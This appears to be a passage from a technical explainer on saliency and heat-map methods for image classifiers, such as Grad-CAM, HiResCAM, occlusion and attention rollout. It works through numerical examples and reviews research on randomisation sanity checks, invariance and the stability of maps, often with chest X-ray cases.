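Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each 2 by 2 cells. The first responds to hazy lung and has a weight of 1 for pneumonia. The second responds to a sharply outlined diaphragm, which counts against pneumonia, and has a weight of −0.5.

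| Cell | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Weighted sum | After clipping at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Upper right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

The weighted sum is the CAM map, and its cells add up to a score of 2. The last column belongs to Grad-CAM.

Most networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove these, add the pooling step and retrain on 1.3 million photographs. After these changes, GoogLeNet left the correct class out of its top five answers for 13.2% of images, up from 11.3%. The resulting maps explain the rebuilt network, not the original. This is less of a problem now, because popular designs such as ResNet and DenseNet already end in global average pooling and one layer of weights. CheXNet is a DenseNet, so its makers could compute CAM maps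 without rebuilding it.

### Grad-CAM and the missing negative evidence

Grad-CAM replaces the learned weights with average gradients, so it doesn't need the special ending. The program runs the image forward, then runs the backward pass from the class score only as far as the chosen convolutional layer. It averages the gradients over each feature map and uses the averages as weights:

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j)

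L_c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_k )

A_k is feature map k, and Z is the number of cells in it. For a network that ends in the layers CAM requires, Grad-CAM's weight α_k equals CAM's weight w_k up to a constant factor, which disappears when the program rescales the heat map. Selvaraju and colleagues prove this and describe Grad-CAM as a generalisation of CAM.

The ReLU in the second formula sets negative cells to zero. In the example, the −2 in the lower right becomes 0, and the finished map shows only the hazy patch. A viewer can't tell that the outline of the diaphragm has halved the score from 4 to 2. The map would look the same if the second filter had responded twice as strongly, giving a score of 0, or not at all, giving a score of 4.

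Selvaraju and colleagues clip because it improves localisation. On a standard set of photographs, the error in drawing a box around the object was 59.65% with clipping and 74.98% without. Taking the absolute value of every gradient reduced the error slightly further, to 58.19%, but in the example, absolute values would colour the diaphragm as evidence for pneumonia. They note that most of the photographs contain objects of only one class, so confusing evidence for a class with evidence against it hardly raises the error. A good result on this test is therefore a weak argument for clipping when the aim is to explain a score.

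Selvaraju and colleagues recover the hidden evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging. In the example, this gives −4 in the upper left and 2 in the lower right, so only the diaphragm remains after clipping. They call the result a counterfactual explanation because it marks regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class.

Clipping and rescaling also hide how low a score is. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that a network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's class, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They present this as robustness, which is true for localisation, but the map is of little use for explaining the network's answer because it marks evidence for a class the network had almost ruled out.

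### 49 numbers for 50,176 pixels

A DenseNet that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels has a final feature map of 7 by 7 cells. When a program stretches this grid over the image, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so one number stands for 1,024 pixels. If the X-ray shows 35 cm of the patient from side to side, each cell is 5 cm wide.

The overlay looks finer than the grid of cells because the program interpolates. Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between the centres of neighbouring cells with intermediate values. If one cell has the value 4 and the next has 0, a pixel halfway between the centres gets 2, and the colour fades evenly over 32 pixels. This fade comes from the interpolation and would look the same whether the evidence in the image ended abruptly or gradually. Each cell also depends on pixels outside the area it covers, because each convolution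 mixes in values from neighbouring positions. By the last layer, a cell can draw on a large part of the image.

Finer grids help with localisation. Zhou and colleagues removed several layers from GoogLeNet, which enlarged its last feature maps from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. The error in locating objects fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though the network became worse at classification. Even a 14 by 14 grid can miss thin objects, which Selvaraju and colleagues suggest is why some of their maps failed to mark bicycles.

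Guided Grad-CAM, introduced in the Grad-CAM paper, multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to show details such as a cat's stripes. The fine lines come from guided backpropagation, which produces nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog". The combined map therefore still locates each class only at the resolution of the coarse Grad-CAM grid.

### The choice of layer

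Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's localisation got steadily worse at earlier layers, which have finer grids but whose filters respond to small local features. LayerCAM, a variant for use at several depths, multiplies each activation by its own gradient, if that gradient is positive, instead of by the average gradient over the whole feature map.

Bhave, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays*, show how much a heat map depends on the layer used to make it. They trained a DenseNet to estimate two heart-wall thicknesses and the inner width of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, from an X-ray and the patient's age and sex. They made LayerCAM maps at seven depths in the network for each of 3,667 test X-rays. The deepest maps marked a broad area over the whole heart. Slightly shallower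 ones stayed within the heart's outline and often marked the left ventricle. The shallowest varied considerably between X-rays, often marking places along the edge of the heart and sometimes a pacemaker.

These maps all come from the same network and the same X-rays, but a viewer who saw only those from the deepest layer would conclude that the network uses the heart as a whole, and could easily miss the pacemakers. Bhave and colleagues therefore recommend looking at shallower layers. They also retrained the network without patients who had pacemakers or implanted defibrillators, and its performance did not change significantly. This suggests that a network can do the task without the devices, but the original network may still have used them. At any one depth, the maps for the three measurements were very similar, so they did not show how the network distinguishes a thick wall from a wide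 chamber.

### Where Grad-CAM marks a place the score ignores

Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong place because it averages the gradients. Suppose a layer has one feature map with two cells. Their activations are (3, 1), and the gradients of the score at those cells are (0, 2). The score is 0 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 2, so the left cell has no effect on it. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1 and multiplies the feature map by 1, which gives (3, 1), a map that peaks on the left. Raising the left activation from 3 to 30 would leave the score at 2 but make the left side of the map ten times as strong.

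Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose skipping the average. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds the products over all feature maps:

H_c(i, j) = Σ_k A_k(i, j) · ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j)

In the example, this gives (0, 2), which sums to the score. LayerCAM also multiplies cell by cell, but it drops the negative gradients, so its maps do not generally sum to the score.

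Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM marks exactly the locations that raise the score if the network has a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer and HiResCAM is applied at that convolutional layer. The score is then a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the gradients are the weights. With several fully connected layers, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has such a guarantee. The proof concerns cells of the last feature map, so it doesn't establish which pixels produced an activation.

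In a network with the CAM ending, all the gradients within one feature map are equal, so averaging them loses nothing, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last layer. Standard ResNets and DenseNets, which many medical classifiers use, have this ending, so the objection doesn't apply to Grad-CAM at their last layer. It still applies at earlier layers and to networks with other endings.

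To compare the methods on photographs, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet and DenseNet without the pooling step. They report that HiResCAM's maps were always at distance 0 from the locations the network used, but this follows from the proof, since they take HiResCAM's own map as the correct answer. Their test with people is more informative. Forty-two online workers compared 250 pairs of maps, and for most classes they judged Grad-CAM's coloured area to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped the outlined objects slightly better on average (31.8% against 29.1% for the ResNet), so the less faithful method looked more convincing and was better at localisation.

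In medicine, the error can also make a sound network look bad. Draelos and Carin show CT scans in which a network detected lung abnormalities. Grad-CAM marked the heart and chest wall, while HiResCAM, applied to the same network and scans, marked the lungs.

### Passing relevance back to the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns an amount of relevance to the chosen class's output and passes it back one layer at a time, without stopping at a late layer. It divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, give a rule for ReLU networks that counts only positive contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its three inputs contributed 2, 1 and −1, the first input receives 4, the second 2 and the third nothing. The total stays the same from layer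 to layer, but, as with Integrated Gradients, other rules that preserve the total give different maps. Chefer and colleagues add that some methods of this type produce almost the same map whichever class the user selects.

### Occlusion maps

An occlusion map, made with a sliding square as Zeiler and Fergus did, requires no gradients or feature maps, only the network's output. At each position of the square, the program records

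drop = S(image) − S(image with the square)

A positive drop means the covered region supported the class. The drop is negative when the score rises, perhaps because the square hid evidence for a competing class.

Occlusion measures actual changes in the output, so it can correct a false impression from the feature maps. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's examples, the most active feature map in the top layer responded to lettering on a car, but the network's output depended most on the wheel. In another, the strongest feature map responded to people's faces, but the output was sensitive to the dog beside them.

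The user has to choose the size of the square. A small square may leave enough of the object visible for the score to stay high everywhere, while a large one spreads the drop over a wide area. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on a photograph of a cat and chose 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. They based that choice on how the map looked, and a nodule 5 pixels wide might need a different size.

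The number of forward passes occlusion needs depends on how far the square moves each time. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a 35-pixel square fits in 190 positions in each direction, so moving it one pixel at a time takes 36,100 forward passes, while moving it seven pixels at a time takes 784. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

The colour of the square affects the result in the same way as the baseline in Integrated Gradients. In the collapsed-lung example, where the score was 1 minus the area's brightness, covering the black area with a black square lowers the score by 0, a grey square by 0.5 and a white square by 1. Any plain square also adds four straight edges that weren't in the patient's X-ray, so part of a drop may be the network's response to the square itself. Tests that delete the highlighted pixels have the same problem.

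A more basic problem arises when two regions carry the same evidence. Suppose both lungs are hazy and the score is the larger of the two amounts of haze, as it might be in a network with max-pooling:

S = max(left, right), with left = right = 1

If either lung alone is enough for a score of 1, covering just the left or just the right leaves the score unchanged. Both drops are 0, so the occlusion map is blank, although the score comes entirely from these two regions and covering both would reduce it to 0. The opposite error occurs if the network needs both regions and the score is the smaller of the two regions' values. Covering either one then removes the whole score, so the two drops add up to 2 for a score of 1.

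Covering regions in pairs would reveal the first problem. This is feasible for a coarse grid of 49 squares, which has 1,176 pairs. But the evidence may be in three or more places, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test.

Grad-CAM and occlusion maps often look alike, but they disagree about much of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues use occlusion as the standard for judging whether Grad-CAM is faithful. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 means that they rank all places in the same order and 0 means no relation. This is low, though higher than occlusion's correlation with CAM (0.208) or guided backpropagation (0.168).

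### What an attention map shows

Transformers, which now do much of the work once done by convolutional networks, offer another quantity to draw. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often of 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. An extra classification token collects the information for the final answer. In every layer, each token i takes in a weighted sum from all the tokens:

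o_i = Σ_j a_ij · v_j

The network computes the vector v_j, called the "value", from token j. It computes the attention weights a_ij by comparing tokens i and j. These weights are never negative, and for each i they add up to 1 over all j. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own weights.

The simplest attention map is a grid of the classification token's attention weights in one layer, usually the last, averaged over the heads. With 16-pixel patches, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which is then enlarged like a Grad-CAM map.

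A large attention weight doesn't imply a large influence on the output, because the weight is multiplied by the patch's value. Suppose three patches have attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their values would add 0, 3 and −4 to the class score at a weight of 1. Their actual contributions are 0, 0.6 and −0.4. The attention map is brightest on the first patch, which contributes nothing, and it doesn't show that the third lowers the class score.

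Value vectors differ in length in real networks too. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that in the language model GPT-2, tokens that get little attention can have very long value vectors. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds twice as much to the sum as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. This accounts for differences in length, but a long vector can still point in a direction that has no effect on the class score.

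### Attention rollout

Depth adds another difficulty. By the last layer, a patch's token has taken in information from many other patches, so attention to that token is not attention to that part of the image. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, follows the weights back to the input. Each layer adds its attention output to the token it started from, so rollout gives half the weight to attention and half to the token itself:

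A = 0.5 · W + 0.5 · I

W is the layer's matrix of attention weights, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, which represents each token keeping its own content. Multiplying these matrices across the layers adds up all the paths from an input patch to the classification token, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows for a small case.

In a model with two layers and two patches, rollout can reverse the last layer's ranking of the patches. Suppose that in the second layer, the classification token puts all its attention on patch 1, and in the first layer, both patch 1 and the classification token put all their attention on patch 2. The raw map of the last layer gives patch 1 a weight of 1 and patch 2 a weight of 0. Rollout gives patch 1 a share of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Patch 2 gets 0.25 through patch 1 and another 0.25 through the classification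 token, for a total of 0.5. The remaining 0.25 is the classification token's own starting content.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. They trained a six-layer network to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then replaced each word in turn with a blank to see how much the answer changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. Raw attention in the first layer, where the tokens have not yet mixed, reached 0.69, so rollout's improvement may come largely from tracing attention back to the input. On a second network, which judged the sentiment of sentences, they compared attention with input gradients instead, and the correlations were close to 0.1 for both raw attention and rollout. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) reports that researchers later extended rollout to images.

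Rollout still uses only the attention weights and ignores the values. It also produces the same map for every class, because the weights do not depend on which score the user wants to explain. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" are identical. Chefer and colleagues add that rollout often highlights irrelevant patches.

### Attention multiplied by its gradient

The gradient of the class score with respect to an attention weight measures how much the score would change if that weight grew. In the example with three patches, these gradients are 0, 3 and −4. Multiplying each by its attention weight gives the patches' actual contributions, which are 0, 0.6 and −0.4. The product depends on the class and reflects both the values and everything the network does after the attention step. In a deep network, the product is only a local estimate and has the same weakness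 as gradient times input where the score has levelled off.

Chefer and colleagues use a more elaborate version. They multiply the gradient by a relevance score from a modified form of LRP, set negative products to zero, average over the heads and combine the layers by matrix multiplication, as in rollout. The resulting map is specific to a class, but as in Grad-CAM, setting negative values to zero hides evidence against that class. They report that the method clearly outperforms earlier ones at outlining objects and in tests that remove patches. They say their goal is to do well on accepted benchmarks, and they leave open whether a good map should cover the whole object or only the parts that determined the label.

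Vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text, also require a choice of which score to explain, because each word of the answer has its own. Selvaraju and colleagues showed the effect of this choice by applying Grad-CAM to an older network that answered questions about pictures. When the network was asked the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for the possible answer "red" marked the hydrant's red lower part, the map for "yellow" marked its yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" marked the whole hydrant. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021) covers transformers that combine two kinds of input.

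A raw attention map for such a model usually shows the weights from one word of the answer to the image tokens. If a separate vision network processes the image first, it mixes information between these tokens before they reach the language part, so a bright cell may carry information from elsewhere in the picture. Rollout has an additional bias in models that generate text word by word, where each token can draw only on earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout then favours the beginning of the sequence. If the patches enter row by row under the same restriction, the map would tend to be too bright at the top of the image.

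## Does the map change when the network changes, and only then?

A user can demand two things of a heat map before asking whether it marks the right places. The map should look different if the network had learned something different, because a map that looks the same for a sound network and a broken one can't help anyone find a fault. It should also stay the same as long as the network's behaviour does. Otherwise, it may vary with details of the network's construction that have no effect on any prediction.

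### Replacing the learned weights

Everything a network learns in training is in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change when those weights are replaced with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues based a randomisation test on this idea. In the cascading version, they randomised the layer closest to the output, recomputed the map, and continued layer by layer down to the input. In another version, they randomised a single layer and left the rest as trained. They ran both on Inception v3, a large network for photographs, which they randomised in 17 stages, and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

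They compared each new map with the original by eye and with four measures. Two are rank correlations, which compare how the maps order the pixels by importance, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local patterns of light and dark, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. All four are close to 0 when one of the maps is pure noise.

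The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as random weights replaced the learned ones. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their signed rank correlation dropped to about 0 almost as soon as the top layers were random, but their SSIM and absolute rank correlation stayed high, and the shape of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization. Although Grad-CAM passed, its SSIM was about as high as that of the two methods that failed.

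For the paper's medical example, Adebayo and colleagues used a child's X-ray from a challenge to estimate age from bones. They made guided backpropagation maps for a network trained on this task and for one of the same design with completely random weights. The two maps were practically indistinguishable, so a doctor convinced by the first would have been equally convinced by the second.

In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. The networks could do this only by memorisation, and they did no better than guessing on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation's map also changed, but it still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit. The Integrated Gradients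 map kept the digit's shape, though the signs changed, and an analyst could easily have mistaken it for a legitimate explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues showed how little a convincing picture proves by comparing the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network or training data. Its output looked strikingly like some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

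### How a random network draws the picture

A map can show the object in an image even if the network has no learned weights, because parts of the computation copy structure from the image. The clearest example is gradient times input, which always leaves pixels with the value 0 blank. For a white digit on a black background, where every background pixel is 0, even random gradients colour only the digit.

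Integrated Gradients has the same problem, since it multiplies by the difference between image and baseline. When Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) left this factor out in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation was only about half as high, and from the third stage of randomisation the maps looked like noise. They advise users to compute a map both with and without the factor to see how much of the map comes from the photograph, although without it the credits no longer add up to the difference in scores. Whether Integrated Gradients passes the test also depends on how the credits are shown. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that the method passes if one compares signed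 credits. Heat maps that show only the size of each credit are therefore less trustworthy than those that also show its sign.

Convolution can produce edges even in a plain gradient map. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum at the end. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are active. In a uniform region the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. An edge in the photograph changes the pattern, so it appears as a line in the map even if the filter is random.

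Guided backpropagation goes further and partly reconstructs the image, as Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed mathematically. A network with one layer of random filters is enough to see why:

S = Σ_k v_k · ReLU(w_k · x)

Here x is the image, w_k is a random filter and v_k is that filter's random weight in the score. A ReLU is active only if w_k · x is positive, which means the filter resembles the image more than the image's negative. Averaging many such filters gives a faint copy of the image. The ordinary gradient adds up the active filters with weights v_k of both signs, so the copies cancel on average and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative v_k, so the remaining copies reinforce each other. Choosing another class changes the v_k, but the filters with positive v_k still add up to a copy of the image. This fits the observation that guided backpropagation produces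 nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog".

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) traced a related weakness in other methods that alter the backward pass to mixing that builds up over many layers. Some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, pass on only positive shares of relevance, which mix at every layer. Suppose each of two units passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to that unit's neighbour. Relevance that starts entirely in the left unit is divided 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two, and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. Relevance that starts entirely in the right unit ends up divided 49.6 to 50.4, almost the same. If the two starting points stand for two classes, their maps will be nearly identical, and randomising the top layers will change the maps little.

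### The choice of task

Maps from two networks may also agree because the same map is right for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. With any saliency method, a trained network's map should therefore mark the digit, and a random network's may well mark it too. They suspect a similar effect in standard photographs, which often show a single object in the centre.

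They therefore built tasks in which the correct map differs from what an untrained network would highlight. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For whole digits, this network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and their maps marked the object that determined the answer.

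The most realistic task used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where the label depended only on the espresso. The trained network was right about 77% of the time. Its maps concentrated on the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both halves. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation did equally well on all these tasks, although Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps mostly by looking at examples.

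Whether a method passes the randomisation test can also depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied one variant of guided backpropagation to several networks that draw boxes around objects, and highlighted one on which it failed.

These experiments show that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the network. The bones may be the right thing to mark in the child's X-ray, in which case the maps for the trained and random networks would match for the reason Yona and Greenfeld give. Even so, a map that looks the same for both networks shows nothing about what the trained one has learned.

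### Noise and leftover layers

The randomisation test can also favour bad maps. Binder and colleagues noticed that guided backpropagation did badly on it but clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in tests that cover the marked regions and measure how the output changes. They looked for the cause of this mismatch in the randomisation test.

One fault is in the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

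(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Two unrelated patterns of noise have a covariance of about 0, so with a small C the whole index is close to 0, which counts as an excellent result. A program that ignored the network and drew random dots would pass easily. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient gets a good score partly because its maps are speckled.

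The other fault is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers, still as trained, don't respond to a patch of grass, the output can't depend on that patch, whatever the upper layers do, and a faithful map leaves it blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues derive a formula that applies when two groups with the same number of activations are given random weights. If one group's activations are ten times as strong and that group raises the weighted sum, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of raising it by more.

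Residual networks change even less, because their extra connections carry signals around the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a 34-layer residual network, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, and the map stayed nearly the same. The network still behaved much as before, so a map that changed completely would have been misleading. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can only show whether randomisation affects a map, and that researchers should not use it to rank methods that pass.

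Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their first version randomises the network from the input upwards, which destroys the strong activations early, and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image to remove speckle. The gradient methods then did worse, while guided backpropagation's results hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so speckle explains a small part of the differences between methods.

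Their second version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more disordered the map becomes when the whole network is random:

(disorder after − disorder before) / disorder before

To measure disorder, a program sorts the pixel values of a map into bins and computes the entropy, which is high when the values spread evenly over many bins. This avoids giving a method a good score just because its maps are unrelated noise, but the bins don't record where the values are in the image, so a map whose bright patch moved from the lung to the shoulder would count as unchanged.

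The ranking of methods depended strongly on the version of the test. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result, and no method was best on all networks and datasets. As a control, Hedström and colleagues included a map of random values, which should rank last. It usually did worse than under the original test, but in some settings SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or a form of relevance propagation ranked slightly below it. In their own check of each version's reliability, the repaired versions scored higher than the original, though none came close to a perfect score.

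### What passing establishes

The maps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree when the network's weights were randomized, so every method passes if any change counts. A pass means that the map depends on the weights and not on image processing alone. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore calls the test the bare minimum for an explanation method.

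Some researchers still expect too much change in the test, or conclude too much from it. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) describes a complete change of the map as the desirable outcome, but a faithful map can't change completely while part of the trained network remains. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low correlations after randomisation and takes them as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That doesn't follow, because random dots would also have produced low correlations.

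### One network, two ways of storing the image

The second requirement is that the map should stay the same as long as the network's behaviour does. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested this by adding a constant to the input. Suppose a network has one input and a weight of 2, so an input of 1 gives a score of 2 × 1 = 2. A second network receives the same image with 3 added to every value, and subtracts 6 from the score to compensate. Its input is 4 and its score is 2 × 4 − 6 = 2. The two networks give the same score for every image.

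The gradient is 2 in both networks, so the plain gradient map passes. Gradient times input fails, because the credit rises from 2 × 1 = 2 to 2 × 4 = 8, four times the score it is supposed to explain.

Many programs shift pixel values by subtracting an average brightness from each image before passing it to the network. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 and a weight of 2, its credit is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. After the program subtracts an average of 0.5, the pixel's value is −0.3 and its credit is −0.6. The map now shows the same pixel as evidence against the class, although neither the original image nor the prediction has changed.

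Integrated Gradients passes or fails depending on how the user defines the baseline. With an array of zeros as the baseline in both networks, the credits are again 2 and 8. With a black image, the baseline value shifts from 0 to 3 in the second network, just as the other inputs shift, so the credit stays at 2 × (4 − 3) = 2. An occlusion map has the same weakness. Covering the pixel with black lowers the score by 2 in both networks, but always filling in the number 0 lowers it by 8 in the second.

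### The same probabilities from different scores

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out a further freedom in networks that end in a softmax. If the same amount is added to every class score, all the probabilities stay the same, and the amount may depend on the image:

exp(S_c + g(x)) / Σ exp(S_k + g(x)) = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k)

The factor exp(g(x)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. But the gradient of each class score now includes the gradient of g.

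Suppose a network gives "husky" a score of 3 and "shih-tzu" a score of 1, so the probability of "husky" is 0.88. If we add ten times the brightness of one background pixel to both scores, and that brightness is 0.5, the scores become 8 and 6 but the probability is still 0.88. The gradient of each score at that pixel rises by 10, which may make the pixel the brightest spot in either class's map. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities. A trained network could therefore contain a shared term like this, but this argument doesn't establish how large the term usually is.

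The shared term cancels if the user maps the difference between the two scores. It also cancels in the gradient of the softmax probability, which subtracts the average gradient over all classes. A detector with a single sigmoid output, such as the pneumonia version of CheXNet, doesn't have this problem, because any change to its score changes the probability.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) showed that someone can even train a network to display misleading maps while its accuracy stays almost the same.

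### Small changes to the image

The second demand applies to similar images as well as to equivalent networks. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for tiny changes to a photograph that would alter the map but not the predicted class. They found pairs of images that look the same to a person but have maps that highlight different places.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) attributed this to the curvature of the network's output, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. Where the curvature is high, a small change to the image can turn the gradient in another direction without changing the score much.

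The network for two hazy lungs, S = max(left, right), is an extreme case. If the left lung has a haze of 1.01 and the right lung 1.00, the score is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the map colours only the left lung. If the two values are swapped, the score is still 1.01 but the gradient is (0, 1), so the map colours only the right lung. A change of 0.01 in each lung has reversed the map. Both maps show sensitivity correctly, since only the hazier lung affects the score. A radiologist who reads them as maps of the evidence would wrongly conclude that one lung is clear.

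Integrated Gradients with a black baseline reverses in the same way, because the hazier lung stays hazier along the whole path and gets all the credit. The cost-sharing method that switches inputs on one at a time is much steadier, giving the hazier lung 0.51 and the other 0.50. SmoothGrad is also steadier, because the added noise makes the left lung hazier in about half of the copies and the right lung hazier in the rest. Its map then shows the average gradient over many similar images instead of the gradient at the patient's own X-ray.

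### Smoothing the network

Another remedy is to smooth the network. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed replacing each ReLU with softplus, a function that rounds off the ReLU's corner:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + exp(βz))

A smaller β gives a rounder corner. The lung network's score is right + ReLU(left − right). Replacing ReLU with softplus at β = 10 gives a gradient of about (0.52, 0.48) at (1.01, 1.00). Swapping the two inputs swaps these nearly equal numbers, so the map barely changes. But the score is now 1.07 instead of 1.01, so the map explains a slightly different network. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that using softplus and a smooth substitute for max-pooling made maps agree better with how the output changed when the image was changed slightly.

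Adversarial training changes the network more thoroughly. Bhusal and colleagues, whose adversarially trained networks had sparser maps but lower accuracy, also tested how stable the maps were by adding noise that didn't change the prediction and comparing the maps before and after by SSIM. The ordinary networks had the least stable maps on all three datasets, and adversarial training made them more stable. Their formulas for a single-layer network suggest that this training will help Integrated Gradients less than the plain gradient. The bound for Integrated Gradients has an extra term that remains even with no curvature, because the credits depend directly on the pixel values.

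However, adversarial training made the maps less stable relative to the class scores on all three datasets. This measure, called relative output stability, is high when the map changes a lot while the scores hardly change, which the second demand forbids. To lower it, Bhusal and colleagues added feature-map smoothing, a block after the network's first stage that blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the originals. The table gives this measure for plain gradient maps (lower is better), with the network's accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

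| Training | Pictures of clothing | Small photographs | Larger photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.03 (89.9%) | 2.33 (90.9%) | 2.74 (96.3%) |
| Adversarial | 13.12 (79.9%) | 2.55 (80.5%) | 2.88 (70.8%) |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 11.77 (80.3%) | 2.54 (80.8%) | 2.77 (66.6%) |

Smoothing recovered about two thirds of the lost stability for clothing and more than that for the larger photographs, but almost none for the small ones. The ordinary networks remained the most stable by this measure in all three columns. On the larger photographs, smoothing also lowered accuracy by 4 points, in addition to the 25 lost through adversarial training. The results also depended on the type of blur. With a median filter, plain gradient maps for clothing became more stable than under ordinary training (10.01), but Integrated Gradients maps became much less stable (11.94, against 7.26 for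 the ordinary network).

Bhusal and colleagues then showed plain gradient maps for images of clothing and small photographs to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for the ordinary networks, 3.08 for the adversarially trained ones and 3.14 for those with smoothing. On these two datasets, the networks whose classifications the students trusted more make about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images as the ordinary ones.

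## Do the highlighted pixels matter to the prediction?

A map can pass the weight-randomisation test and still highlight the wrong pixels. A more direct check is to remove the pixels the map marks as important and measure the change in the network's output. If the map ranks a patch of lung first, removing that patch should lower the predicted probability of pneumonia more than removing a low-ranked patch.

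### Deletion and insertion

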